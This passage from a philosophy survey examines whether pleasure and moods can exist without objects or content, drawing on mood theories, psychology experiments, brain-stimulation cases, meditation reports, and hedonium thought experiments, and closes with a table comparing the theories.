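Cassaghi's evidence that moods lack content comes partly from how people explain behaviour. "Benny ran away from the room because she was anxious" is a complete explanation, but "because she believed" and "because she feared" are not. He adds that giving the anxiety an object would make the explanation worse. If Benny's anxiety presented her whole environment as dangerous, it would give her no reason to leave the room, since the corridor would be dangerous too. This is a problem for the view that moods are about everything. It is less of a problem for Mendelovici, because an unbound property need not give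 Benny a reason for running, and her anxiety might make her afraid of the room.

Cassaghi says only Eric Lormand had previously claimed that moods have no phenomenal character. Lormand argued in 1996 that every state with phenomenal character is liable to produce one of two illusions. People may take something mental to have properties of non-mental things, or something non-mental to have properties of mental things. He thought moods produce neither illusion. Cassaghi accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument, because an elated person may take both the world and her own mood to be wonderful.

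He suggests that a mood is a *functional state*, defined by its causes and effects. Elation, for example, makes joy and cheerful thoughts more likely and sadness less likely. People pay slight attention to the feelings in these emotions, especially the bodily ones, without noticing what each emotion is about. The feelings then seem like a single diffuse feeling, which people wrongly attribute to the mood.

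On this account a blissful mood causes pleasures but is not one itself. The good feeling consists of a series of joys, perhaps at the light, the bath and the free day, and each joy has an object. If the mood caused no joys or other pleasant experiences, it would not feel like anything.

Cassaghi's account fits anxiety fairly well, because an anxious person has many small fears that she might confuse with one another. It fits serenity less well, since a serene person may have few emotions of any kind. The account also requires Emily to have felt some joy before she could seem to feel elated, but she may have felt elated as soon as she woke.

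Cassaghi's argument also explicitly assumes intentionalism. He wants to show what an intentionalist should say about moods, rather than to prove intentionalism to its critics. Someone who is more confident that elation feels good than that every feeling has content can accept that moods lack content and reject intentionalism. Cassaghi considers the objection that a mood might cause emotions without content, such as a sudden joy about nothing. He answers that there are no such emotions if intentionalism is true, so his account does not help us decide whether such a joy is possible.

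### Representation without direction

Bradley (2024), in *The puzzle of mood rationality*, starts from three claims that cannot all be true: moods are not directed at anything, only states directed at something can be rational, and moods are rational. Most philosophers reject the third claim and treat moods as mere causes of what people think and do, but Bradley keeps it. He distinguishes *intentionality*, which concerns how a mental state seems to the person in it, from *representation*, as cognitive scientists use the term. He thinks that moods lack intentionality but represent something, and that this representation is enough to make them rational. His account of what they represent draws on a "Valuationist" approach in affective neuroscience.

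On this kind of view, Emily's bliss is about nothing as far as she can tell, and she has not overlooked anything. But a scientist who studied her brain could find that the bliss represented something, perhaps that things were going well for her. The bliss might then give her a reason to accept an invitation. If a drug produced the same bliss when everything was going badly, it would presumably mislead her. This resembles Price's idea that apprehensive moods carry information about danger.

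Bradley and Mendelovici both say that bliss has content but no object, though they mean different things by "content". Mendelovici means something that Emily feels, whereas Bradley means something that scientists might discover. This makes his proposal easier to test, but it does less to explain why bliss feels good. Mendelovici thinks that content can explain a feeling only if the two match, as the shape someone represents when she sees a circle matches what seeing it is like. She rejects the idea that moods represent hormone levels partly because nothing in how a mood feels matches a hormone level. Information that things are going well may match bliss a little better, but a computer could store that information without feeling anything. So a felt-quality theorist could agree that bliss represents something in Bradley's sense and still hold that bliss is a pleasure because of how it feels.

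### A property of nothing or a felt quality

Mendelovici and a felt-quality theorist could agree that Emily is elated about nothing, and that her elation feels like delight at a friend's visit. They disagree about whether the wonderfulness is something her experience represents or a quality it has, though it is unclear how much this difference matters.

A state that represents something can usually be wrong, unlike one that merely has a quality. A visual experience of a blue sea is wrong if the sea is grey. But Emily's mood does not attribute wonderfulness to anything, so it cannot be wrong about anything. Mendelovici can reply that the idea of a cat cannot be wrong on its own either. It is still a representation, plausibly because it can combine with other ideas to form thoughts that can be wrong. Similarly, elation might represent wonderfulness because it can combine with a representation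 of a visit to form delight at the visit.

The disagreement would then be partly about how the mind works. Mendelovici thinks that moods and emotions share components, which can occur alone or attach to representations of objects. Cassaghi thinks that a mood causes emotions without being part of them. Psychologists might find evidence for either view, for example by studying whether irritability and irritation at a person involve the same process. But evidence of a shared component would not refute literal projectivism, since that component could be a felt quality that people sometimes attribute to objects.

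We can imagine an animal that feels elation exactly like Emily's but can never be delighted *at* anything. If elation represents wonderfulness only because it can combine with representations of objects, the animal's elation represents nothing. Mendelovici cannot accept this, because she thinks how a state feels is identical to what it represents, so two states that feel the same must have the same content. She would have to say the animal's elation represents wonderfulness just because it feels as it does. But then it is hard to see what "it represents wonderfulness" adds to "it feels wonderful", and the disagreement seems to be mostly about words.

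A general theory of representation could make the disagreement more substantive. If a mental state represents what it tracks, as Cutter and Tye think, scientists could in principle find out whether elation represents anything. But Mendelovici says that emotions track real, complicated properties, such as being likely to cause harm, while representing simpler affective properties that nothing has. No mental state could track properties that nothing has, so a tracking theory might show that elation has content, but not the content she has in mind.

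Intentionalists might prefer Mendelovici's description because it allows a single theory to cover every experience, or because they hope to explain all feelings in physical terms by explaining representation. Bordini thinks that neither reason is strong enough. Intentionalism can fulfil the hope of a physical explanation only if it is true of every experience, so that hope cannot show that it is true of moods. Itches, orgasms and blurry vision also raise doubts about intentionalism. He is right that intentionalists cannot appeal to unity whenever they meet an apparent counterexample. Unity might reasonably break a tie if intentionalism worked for everything except moods, but the pleasure of an orgasm is as much in dispute as the pleasure of elation.

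## What experiments and clinical cases show

Like Mendelovici, the psychologist James Russell thinks that moods and emotions share a component. In his view, every mood and emotion contains a simple feeling, which he calls *core affect*, that can occur with or without an object. If he is right, Emily's cheerfulness and a sister's joy at her brother's letter could contain the same good feeling, although only the joy is about something.

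### Core affect

In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) describes core affect as a blend of pleasantness and arousal. Pleasantness runs from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy, and arousal runs from sleep to frenetic excitement. Elation and serenity are both pleasant, but elation involves much more arousal. Russell compares core affect to felt body temperature. People can notice how warm they feel whenever they like, and they can feel hot without knowing why.

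On this theory, a mood is core affect that lasts for a while without an object, or with only a vague one. An emotion begins when the person attributes the feeling to something. When a bear steps into Alice's path, she feels terrible and attributes this to the bear. These attributions are usually quick and automatic, and they can be wrong. Hormones, the time of day, the immune system and a week of stress all affect how someone feels, and nobody can observe these causes at work.

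Russell thinks a feeling gets its object when someone attributes it to a cause, but a person can know that coffee made her cheerful without being cheerful about the coffee. So an experiment on what people believe causes their feelings gives only indirect evidence of what those feelings are about.

It is also unclear whether core affect lacks content. Russell says that it is not about anything, but he also calls it an assessment of one's current condition, and an assessment can be wrong. He compares it with temperature, but someone with a rising fever may feel cold when her body is hot, and her feeling then seems to misrepresent her body. If core affect is similar, it may have content, with the person's own condition as its object.

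Euphoria and quiet contentment seem to differ in more than how pleasant they are, which is a problem for Bramble. Russell's theory helps here, because he can say that they also differ in arousal. But then, as Broad would have expected, neither state consists only of pleasantness.

Russell stipulates what he means by core affect, so his definitions cannot show that people ever have it without an object. Better evidence would be a feeling that stayed the same while its object changed or disappeared. Researchers could look for one by inducing a feeling without people knowing how, then finding out what, if anything, they took it to be about.

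### Sad students and rainy days

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported the best-known experiments of this kind in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They wanted to know why people think better of their lives when in a good mood. They suspected that people consult their feelings and mistake a passing mood for a sign of how their lives are going. An alternative explanation was that happy people tend to remember happy events.

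Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that, for their first experiment, they put 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproof room. They told some students that the room had made others feel tense and depressed, and told some that it had made others feel elated. They told a control group nothing about the room's effects on mood. The students then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated how satisfied they were with life.

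Students who had described a sad event were generally less satisfied than those who had described a happy one. But their sadness did not lower their satisfaction ratings if they thought the room made people depressed, and it lowered them more if they thought the room made people elated. The memory explanation does not predict these differences among the sad students, because they had all just recalled something sad.

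The experiment shows that people can treat a feeling about one thing as evidence about something else. It does not show that a feeling can lack an object, because the students' sadness was presumably about the event they had just described. People might make this mistake because feelings are separable from their objects, but they might also make it because they are careless. A man who is angry about a parking fine may judge his dinner harshly, although his anger is still about the fine.

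We also learn less from the experiment about pleasure than about sadness, since beliefs about the room made no difference to students in a good mood. Schwarz and Clore had expected this because they thought people feel more need to explain bad moods than good ones. If they are right, Emily may say she is cheerful about nothing because she hasn't wondered why she is cheerful.

In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people, some on the first two sunny days of spring and others on later rainy days. When the interviewer did not mention the weather, people's average ratings of their life satisfaction were 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days, on a scale from one to ten, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012) in *Subjective Well-Being*. When the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", rain no longer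 lowered people's ratings.

Emily's mood is more like low spirits on a wet day than sadness about a particular memory, because someone in low spirits may have nothing in mind to be sad about. But the low spirits could still be about the day, or about a world that looks worse in the rain.

Later researchers found much smaller effects of weather. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to an Australian survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, so they could compare each person's answers on different days. A day with one standard deviation more sunlight than average raised life satisfaction by only 0.012 on a scale from zero to ten. The difference between the best and worst combinations of sunlight, air pressure and wind was 0.32, compared with 1.71 in 1983.

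Feddersen and colleagues think this small effect is real, but Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, calls it basically zero. He notes that Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect in a sample of about a million Americans, even when the weather was unusual for the season. He also notes that the 1983 difference is larger than the difference in satisfaction between recently married and recently widowed people. In *Can sunshine make you happier?*, Dolan (2025) describes a study by Shiwen Liu, Xin Zhang and Caiyi Zhao that followed nearly 30,000 people in China between 2010 and 2018 and found that they were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days. Weather probably affects how people judge their lives, but by much less than the 1983 experiment suggested.

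This does not refute the theory that people mistake a mood for a judgement about their lives. Schwarz objected that the later studies Simonsohn discusses did not measure mood, and Simonsohn agrees that their results do not show that the theory is wrong. The Australian results give the theory some support. Weather had almost no effect on satisfaction with particular things, such as a job or health, and less effect on people who had more experience of the survey. Feddersen and colleagues suggest that people are more open to such influences when a question is hard to answer. But the original telephone experiment is weak evidence, because it was small and found an implausibly large effect.

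If people do use moods as information, it does not follow that moods have content. Schwarz and Clore discuss experiments by Leonard Martin and colleagues in which feeling happy could lead someone to judge that a sad story had failed. Schwarz and Clore argue that the happy feeling still indicates that the story was enjoyable, and an enjoyable story is a poor sad story, just as a sweet cookie is a poor salty snack. The good feeling would then indicate the same thing whether the judgement was favourable or unfavourable. This fits the view that moods represent goodness, but indicating something does not require representing it. A rash can indicate measles without representing measles, and a felt quality without content might be informative in the same way.

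### Unseen faces and a new drink

Russell argues that the same core affect can appear in different forms, and cites work that Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger presented in 2000. According to him, they produced it with stimuli too brief to notice, and it became a mood in some circumstances and liking for a drink in others. That would be good evidence for his theory, because the same feeling would occur both with and without an object.

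In 2005 the same three psychologists published experiments in which people classified faces as male or female. Before each one, a happy, neutral or angry face appeared too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of an unfamiliar drink after happy faces than after angry ones, although they reported no difference in how they felt.

*Taking gambles at face value* summarises other findings of this kind and concludes that facial expressions influence behaviour whether or not they change the feelings people report. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* also found that happy or angry faces could alter how much people consumed. It made no significant difference whether the faces were shown too briefly to see or were merely inconspicuous. Emotional words tended to have the opposite effect, so a positive stimulus does not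 always make people consume more.

The 2005 experiments give Russell less support than he finds in the earlier work. If the happy faces did not make participants feel better, they did not produce a mood. Participants may instead have had an unconscious positive reaction. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* distinguishes such reactions from conscious feelings and from inferences about what a face means. Carruthers would be willing to call the reaction an unconscious pleasure, but pleasure in the sense used here must be felt, so the reaction cannot be an example of pleasure without an object.

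Participants may instead have felt slightly better without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that demanding tasks may reduce activity in brain systems that represent how a person feels. The unseen faces might then have improved participants' moods too slightly for a questionnaire to detect. Alternatively, the faces might have made participants want the drink more without making anything more pleasant.

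Whichever interpretation is right, the experiments support the view that the brain can evaluate one thing positively and apply that evaluation to another. The face caused the positive reaction, but participants responded more favourably to the drink as a result. This makes it more plausible that pleasantness could occur without being attached to any object. But the participants had a drink in front of them, so the experiments do not show what would have happened without a suitable object. An unattached positive reaction might feel like Emily's cheerfulness, or it might feel like nothing.

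### Mirth and bliss from an electrode

Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce noticeable feelings. Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of patients with epilepsy before operating, to find the source of their seizures and learn what nearby areas do. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a sixteen-year-old girl who laughed and felt amused when they stimulated a small area near the front of her brain. She laughed for longer when they increased the current. She attributed her laughter to whatever she could see, such as a picture of a horse or the people standing around her.

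The current might have made the horse seem funny to her. Her amusement would then have been about the horse, even though the horse had not caused it. Another possibility is that her amusement had no object and she invented one.

The girl's explanations fit either interpretation. People often invent reasons for what they do, and she had good reason to look for an explanation when she found herself laughing. It would help to know whether the horse seemed funny before she started laughing, or whether she could be just as amused while insisting that nothing was funny. Hiding the horse would not settle the question, since she might then find a thought or the whole experiment funny.

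Epilepsy can also cause bliss without stimulation. In an *ecstatic seizure*, a person may feel total bliss, become unusually aware of herself and lose her sense of time. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* cites a review of 52 published cases and notes that some patients are reluctant to take medication because they want to keep having the pleasant feelings. Some cases may go unreported because patients can be unwilling to describe such personal experiences.

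Doctors once attributed ecstatic seizures mainly to the temporal lobe. According to *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, Fabienne Picard and A. D. Craig came to suspect the insula, which helps people sense the state of their bodies. Patients described physical well-being and heightened self-awareness, and the insula seemed likely to be involved in both. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* includes a scan of one patient whose blood flow during a seizure increased most near the middle of the right insula. Such a scan can't show whether the increased activity caused the bliss.

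Brain stimulation gives better evidence about causes. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman who had had blissful seizures since she was twelve. They began with feelings of floating and of air flowing from her stomach, and colours seemed more intense. The seizures started in her temporal lobe and spread quickly to the front of the insula. When doctors stimulated that area, she felt "a very pleasant funny sensation of floating and a sweet shiver" in her arms, as she did at the start of her seizures. Stimulating her amygdala made her anxious and caused an unpleasant pressure in her upper abdomen.

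The case shows that stimulating the insula can cause a very pleasant experience, but this woman's pleasure may well have had an object. Massin could say that she enjoyed the floating and the shiver. An intentionalist could say that her experience falsely represented her body as in a wonderful state, much as phantom pain may represent a missing foot as in a bad one. This suggestion is plausible because the insula helps people sense their bodies. But the insula may do other things too, and the bliss might be a felt quality that accompanied the bodily sensations.

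In *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, Picard, Mulatti, Nilsson and colleagues (2026) report on three patients whose own seizures were not ecstatic. Stimulating the insula repeatedly produced ecstatic experiences in all three, without setting off the abnormal electrical activity that can follow stimulation. One woman said it was like being with her daughter on a sunny summer day in a meadow full of flowers, and everything being well. Another felt "as one with the whole universe". The third felt intensely serene and happy.

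These experiences are difficult to classify. The first patient may have been happy about the imagined meadow and her daughter, or may have mentioned them only to convey how good she felt. The second patient's experience seems to have had an object, the universe. The third patient's happiness is the best candidate for a pleasure without an object, because the brief description mentions none. But a doctor would have to ask whether the patient was happy about something, and the patient might be unable to answer.

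Picard and colleagues suggest that everyone may have the brain network behind these experiences, not only people with ecstatic seizures. The new cases make this more plausible, but it is surprising that the researchers know of only two earlier cases in patients without such seizures. The effect might depend on stimulating a very specific spot, or only some people might be susceptible to it.

None of these patients had an otherwise empty mind. The 23-year-old felt a shiver and a sense of floating, and the others were awake enough to describe their experiences. The drinkers' minds were not empty either, since they could see faces and taste a drink. Meditators' reports of bliss without thoughts come closer to describing pleasure on its own. Stimulation can show that a small electric current is enough to start bliss in a working brain, but not that the stimulated area could produce bliss without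 the rest of the brain.

### Liking without wanting

Berridge has studied whether animals can enjoy things without wanting them. He uses "wanting" for a kind of motivation that draws an animal towards a reward, often when it sees or smells something associated with that reward, and "liking" for the positive reaction to the reward itself. He measures liking in rats partly by their faces, because they lick their lips when they taste sugar and open their mouths wide when they taste something bitter.

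In some rats, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all of the brain's dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar touched their tongues. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat much more without making them lick their lips more. So wanting can disappear or increase while liking stays the same. Something similar may happen to people with addictions, who can crave a drug they no longer much enjoy.

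These findings are a serious problem for the view that enjoying something consists in being motivated to get it, but less so for Heathwood, whose definition concerns wanting a sensation while it lasts, not seeking it beforehand. A rat that doesn't seek sugar might still want the taste once the sugar is in its mouth. What Berridge calls wanting may also be closer to a mere disposition to pursue things than to the genuine attraction Heathwood has in mind. An addict's craving is harder to classify, because it can feel like a powerful attraction. But the craving is usually to get the drug, and the addict may not want the sensation when it comes.

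Heathwood could say that what Berridge calls liking is the desire that makes a sensation pleasant. The experiments would not refute this view, but they would give it little support, since the rat would behave the same way if it liked the taste because the taste felt good, as felt-quality theorists would say.

Carruthers objects to desire theories for a different reason. He says that people often take pleasure in finishing an onerous task without wanting the finishing to continue or wanting another task of that kind. This is a good objection to the view that enjoying something means wanting it to go on. Heathwood can answer that a woman who has just finished her tax return is pleased that it is finished, believes that it is, and wants it to be. He would still have to show that she wants this for its own sake, since she may want it only so that she can do something else.

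Carruthers also thinks desire theorists have the explanation backwards. On his view, when someone considers eating an apple, her brain responds to the imagined apple with some pleasure, and her desire for the apple consists partly in that response. But the dopamine experiments show that such a response need not lead to action, because the rats seemed to like sugar but still did not eat. The experiments do not show whether the rats felt pleasure at the thought of eating it.

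The rats without dopamine may not have felt pleasure even when they tasted the sugar. Rats can still lick their lips at sweet tastes after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain. If those rats feel nothing, the facial reaction can occur without pleasure, and Berridge needs other evidence that the rats without dopamine enjoyed the sugar. Their brains were otherwise largely intact, which makes it more likely that they did.

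Even if they did, their pleasure may have had an object, since they were responding to a taste. Someone who thinks all pleasure is a kind of liking, and all liking is directed at something, can therefore accept Berridge's findings.

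## A mind with nothing in it but bliss

Experiments may never show whether a pleasure can occur alone, because someone whose mind contained only bliss could not report this at the time without also having a thought. Philosophers therefore have to rely on theories of pleasure and thought experiments. The most natural thought experiment is to imagine a cheerful person and then remove everything from their mind except the cheerfulness.

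### Taking things away from Emily

Suppose Emily, who has just woken up cheerful, loses her other experiences one after another. She stops seeing the light through the curtains, then stops hearing the street. She stops feeling the sheets, then her arms and legs, then her breathing and heartbeat. Finally her thoughts stop, including the thought that it is Saturday. If she is still cheerful, her mind contains a pleasure and nothing else.

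This *subtraction argument* doesn't show that Emily could lose all her other experiences and stay cheerful. Its early steps are easy to accept, since people can be cheerful in the dark or in a silent room, and no particular sensation seems essential to a good mood. But a good mood might still require some other experience, just as a choir needs some singers even if it could do without any one of them.

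A defender can avoid this mistake by removing Emily's other experiences one at a time without restoring any. She stays cheerful without light, then without light or sound, and so on until only her cheerfulness is left. The argument is then valid, but it depends on the last step, and the earlier steps provide no evidence for that one because in each of them Emily still has some other experience that her cheerfulness might need.

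Suppose that warmth is the only other experience she has left. The rival theories agree about her up to this point but disagree about what happens when the warmth ends. If a mood consists of changes in how other experiences feel, all that remains of her cheerfulness is the extra pleasantness of the warmth, which ends when the warmth does. If pleasantness is a tone, it also ends then, because it needs an experience as loudness needs a sound. If Bramble is right that pleasure is a distinctive feeling, it could outlast the warmth. So people will judge this last step by the theory they already accept, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

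It is also unclear which experiences Emily has to lose. Her cheerfulness probably includes some energy, which Russell would call arousal. If the energy counts as part of her mood, she can keep it, but then her final state is not pure pleasantness. If she has to lose it, what remains is hardly cheerfulness, and the fact that people often feel cheerful about nothing is poor evidence that anyone could feel what remains.

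Imagination doesn't help much with the last step. Someone who pictures Emily at the end may picture her noticing how wonderful she feels, which is a thought, or floating in darkness and silence, which people can experience. People can also leave something out of a picture without picturing its absence. A novelist who never mentions the colour of a character's eyes has not described a man whose eyes have no colour. But failing to imagine pure bliss would not show that it is impossible, since a person blind from birth may be unable to imagine red, which other people see.

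### From no object to nothing else

Emily's cheerfulness could depend on the light, the sheets or the day even if it was never about them, just as a ripple depends on water without being about it. The subtraction argument is appealing partly because her mood seems to have no object, which may make it seem that the mood never needed these things.

The inference would work if a pleasure could depend only on what it was about. Hume's principle that distinct things can exist without each other does not establish this, because it applies only to things that are wholly distinct. Emily's cheerfulness is not about the warmth, but it may still not be wholly distinct from it, just as a ripple is not wholly distinct from the water because it is a movement of the water. Felt-quality theorists disagree about whether pleasantness is similarly a way of feeling warm or a separate feeling that comes with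 the warmth. The fact that a pleasure has no object does not settle that disagreement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the subject by contrasting pleasure as an "isolable experience" with "cognitively entangled" states. This useful contrast leaves out a third possibility. The pleasantness of warmth might involve no thought, and so not be cognitively entangled, but still be impossible to isolate from the warmth.

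Perhaps we can describe a mind that contains only bliss without contradicting ourselves. This would be evidence against the view that the meaning of "pleasure" rules out such a mind. It would not prove that the mind is possible, since we can also describe water without hydrogen without contradicting ourselves, even though such water is impossible.

A felt-quality theorist can reply that pleasure differs from water. Something could look and taste like water without being water, because water has a hidden chemical nature, but nothing could feel exactly like bliss without being bliss. Saul Kripke made the same point about pain. The reply shows that if a mind could feel blissful and have no other experience, it would contain an isolated pleasure, but it doesn't show that any mind could feel that way, because felt qualities may be connected in ways people overlook. For example, someone might think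 she can conceive of a red with no particular brightness until she notices that every red she has seen had one. So the apparent coherence of pure bliss is only modest evidence that it is possible.

### Bliss in meditation

Some meditators say they have been in a state much like Emily's last one. Buscicchi and van der Deijl cite reports of an intensely enjoyable "mental silence" without thoughts or wants, and quote Smith's statement that "the sense of object disappears" in sustained meditation. They also cite a 2014 study in which Hinterberger and colleagues recorded electrical activity in meditators' brains. The researchers found that both the resting rhythms and the higher frequencies were weaker during what they call "thoughtless emptiness", and took this to suggest fewer conscious representations and perhaps less awareness of the senses. But the meditators may still have had some representations,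 and the recordings don't show whether they felt good.

Buscicchi and van der Deijl use the reports to argue that three claims cannot all be true:

- Meditators sometimes experience pleasant bliss.
- While they do, their minds contain no thoughts or attitudes.
- People experience bliss because of attitudes that involve an object and a belief in that object.

An attitude theorist might deny that the meditators were in bliss. The meditators describe their experience afterwards, when they have thoughts and attitudes again, and they may be pleased to look back on a state that felt neutral at the time. This could explain some reports of mild bliss, but it is a strained explanation of reports of intense bliss. The theorist also can't dismiss the reports just because introspection is unreliable. As Buscicchi and van der Deijl point out, the claim that bliss always has an object depends on introspection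 too.

A more promising reply is to deny that the meditators' minds are empty of attitudes. A meditator who reports having no wants means that she noticed none. Heathwood allows for unnoticed desires, so he can say that she wanted her bliss for its own sake all along. Feldman can say something similar about belief. He thinks the calm pleasure Epicurus praised is pleasure taken in one's own lack of pain, so a meditator might likewise take pleasure in the quiet of her mind. Buscicchi and van der Deijl object that meditators are trying to get away from this sort of judgement. But people have beliefs without making judgements, as when a man in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Feldman's difficulty is explaining how a belief that plays no part in the meditator's conscious life could help to make her feel so good.

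The remaining option is to deny that bliss requires attitudes of this kind. Felt-quality theorists deny it, and some attitude theorists can too. Heathwood's definition of sensory pleasure requires a desire for the sensation and does not mention belief. The reports are therefore a bigger problem for Feldman, whose theory always requires a belief, than for a theory like Heathwood's, which only requires the meditator to want what she is feeling. They are most damaging to anyone who thinks the attitude must be conscious.

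### Whether awareness counts as an object

Even a meditator without thoughts seems to be aware of something, if only of being aware. A hedonic intentionalist could say that her bliss is about this awareness. Buscicchi and van der Deijl answer this objection in a footnote. They cite Dunne and colleagues, who describe practices in Tibetan Buddhism and contemporary mindfulness in which a person consciously monitors the quality of her attention without using propositions or disturbing her attention to focus on an object.

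This answer is not convincing as it stands. Monitoring the quality of one's attention involves being aware of that quality, which seems to be an object of the awareness, even if the awareness is faint and wordless. A woman reading in a kitchen can be aware of the hum of the fridge without attending to it. Similarly, the description shows that the meditator is not concentrating on her awareness, but that awareness could still have an object.

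A further question is whether the bliss has an object. Suppose the meditator is aware of her own awareness, and this awareness feels blissful. Brentano would say the awareness is its own secondary object. But if the bliss is just how the awareness feels, there is no separate pleasure directed at the awareness, and the bliss has no object distinct from itself. Massin's view requires both an awareness and a distinct enjoyment of it. The reports don't show whether there are two, and someone absorbed in meditation would probably stop being absorbed if she tried to find out.

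The same uncertainty makes it unclear whether the bliss occurs alone. If awareness is a separate experience, the meditator's mind contains awareness as well as bliss. If awareness is only the consciousness that every experience involves, it is already part of the bliss, and the mind need contain nothing else. Someone who describes a state of pure blissful awareness may mean either.

### What people mean by orgasmium

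Carl Shulman introduced the word *hedonium* in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He defined it as *computronium* (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. The equivalent for pain is *dolorium*. He asked whether the same energy would produce as much pleasure as pain, and by default he expected that it would.

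Shulman argued that pleasure and pain have similar requirements to the extent that they involve conscious reflection, memory and decision-making. He did not say how much they involve these things, so his argument is compatible with hedonium that has a fairly complicated mind or almost no mind. If pleasure needs intentional content, pain presumably does too, so his comparison could still hold.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines an artificial intelligence (AI) whose final goal is pleasure and which fills the universe with hedonium, in the form of digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, the AI omits every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, without memory, perception, language or the ability to plan and control actions. It might also simulate that circuitry only roughly, look up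 the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

A mind like this would contain little besides bliss, but Bostrom does not say that the bliss would lack content. He says that the AI omits whatever is not essential to pleasure under its own definition of pleasure. A mistaken definition could be disastrous. If Berridge is right that wanting and liking can occur separately, an AI that copied the wrong part of the reward circuitry might fill the universe with craving but no enjoyment.

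Another scenario in the same book starts with complete human minds. An AI with the goal of making people happy copies their brains into a computer, gives the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, records one minute of ecstasy and repeats it forever. That minute might include colours, memories and the sense of having a body. So an experience designed to maximise pleasure could still have a great deal of content.

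LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and AI, uses "hedonium" and "orgasmium" as names for a "homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" that is always in supreme bliss. A limited consciousness could still represent something, and a homogeneous substance need not have simple experiences. A wall of televisions all showing the same film is homogeneous, but the film may have a complicated plot. On an old discussion page of the LessWrong wiki, a commenter objects to equating orgasmium with *utilitronium*, defined in the comment as matter optimised for the maximum utility of its creator. Utilitronium need not be sentient.

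The post *hedonium is ai alignment* recommends packing the universe as densely as possible with positive valence, and suggests devices that simulate "an enlightened monk at peak bliss". If the monk's bliss includes awareness of awareness, the simulated bliss would too. The post defines valence by which moments of life a person would prefer to relive. This definition suits attitude theories, though a felt-quality theorist could accept the preference as a sign of how good a moment felt.

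These descriptions specify how much pleasure orgasmium would contain, but not whether that pleasure would represent anything. Whether it would depends on what pleasure is.

### The symmetry theory of valence

In the 2010s, Michael Johnson proposed the *symmetry theory of valence*, which he developed with Andrés Gómez Emilsson. It explains the pleasantness of an experience by its structure rather than by attitudes or content. The theory assumes that for every experience there is a mathematical object, such as a very complicated shape, that captures everything about how the experience feels. The more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. Something is symmetrical if one can change it in some way and leave it looking the same. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and a circle looks the same after any turn, so the circle is more symmetrical.

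If the theory is true, pleasure does not need an object or content. Delight at a letter, a cheerful mood with no object, and an experience that represents nothing could all have equally symmetrical structures.

The evidence for the theory is weak and mostly indirect. There is no agreed method for writing down the mathematical object that corresponds to an experience, so nobody can measure its symmetry and compare this with how pleasant the experience is. Researchers could instead measure, for example, whether brain rhythms fit together more harmoniously when people feel good. A positive result would be interesting, but it would not show that the experience itself has a symmetrical structure, or that symmetry makes an experience pleasant rather than only tending to accompany pleasure.

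Musical harmony gives the theory some initial appeal, since people often find two notes pleasant together when their frequencies are in a simple ratio such as 3:2. But people also enjoy dissonant music, and a plain grey wall is much more symmetrical than a view of mountains. A defender can answer that the theory concerns the whole experience, and that someone staring at the wall may be bored and restless in irregular ways. This answer is fair in principle, but without an independent way to measure the whole experience, a defender could give it to every counterexample.

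The theory is also awkward to apply to a mind that contains only bliss, because simpler experiences have less structure. A single point looks the same however one turns it, but only because it has no parts. Defenders have to say whether an experience with just one quality would be extremely pleasant because of this kind of symmetry, or not pleasant at all. If symmetry makes an experience pleasant only when many parts fit together, bliss could exist without content but would still require complexity.

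### What each theory would require

The table below compares the theories. A pleasure counts as isolated if the mind contains no other experience, even if it has unconscious processes or unfelt desires. Some answers are consequences of the theories that their defenders have not discussed.

| Theory | Objectless pleasure? | Contentless pleasure? | Isolated pleasure? | What orgasmium would have to contain |
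|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic intentionalism (Massin) | No | No | Only if the pleasure need not be about another experience | An enjoyment with an object distinct from itself |
| Feeling-sensations (Husserl) | Yes | Yes | Left open | A pleasant bodily sensation |
| Attitude theories (Feldman, Heathwood) | Yes, for sensory pleasure | Yes, for sensory pleasure | Yes, if the attitude is unfelt | A sensation and an attitude in its favour |
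| Felt evaluations (Helm) | No | No | Perhaps, if the other concerns are unconscious | An evaluation supported by a wide pattern of concerns |
| Hybrid theory (Lin) | No | No | Yes, if the sensation and the liking count as one experience | A felt liking for a state of affairs |
| Distinctive feeling (Bramble) | Yes | Yes | Apparently | The feeling of pleasure |
| Hedonic tone or dimension (Broad, Kagan, Moen) | Yes, if some experiences lack objects | Yes, if some experiences lack content | Yes, but not pleasantness without another quality | One experience with a further quality, such as warmth |
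| Adverbial theory (Aydede) | Yes, if some sensations lack objects | Yes, if some sensations lack content | Yes | A sensation and systems for motivation and learning |
| Moods as changes to other experiences | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, for moods | At least one other experience for the mood to alter |
| Evaluativism (Bain, Carruthers) | Only if an experience can represent bare goodness | No | Yes | A representation of value |
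| Reflexive imperativism (Barlassina and Khan Hayward) | No, but its only object may be itself | No | Yes | A state that commands its own continuation |
| Bare properties (Mendelovici) | Yes, for moods | No | Perhaps | A representation of wonderfulness |
| Symmetry theory (Johnson) | Yes | Yes | Yes | An experience with a very symmetrical structure |

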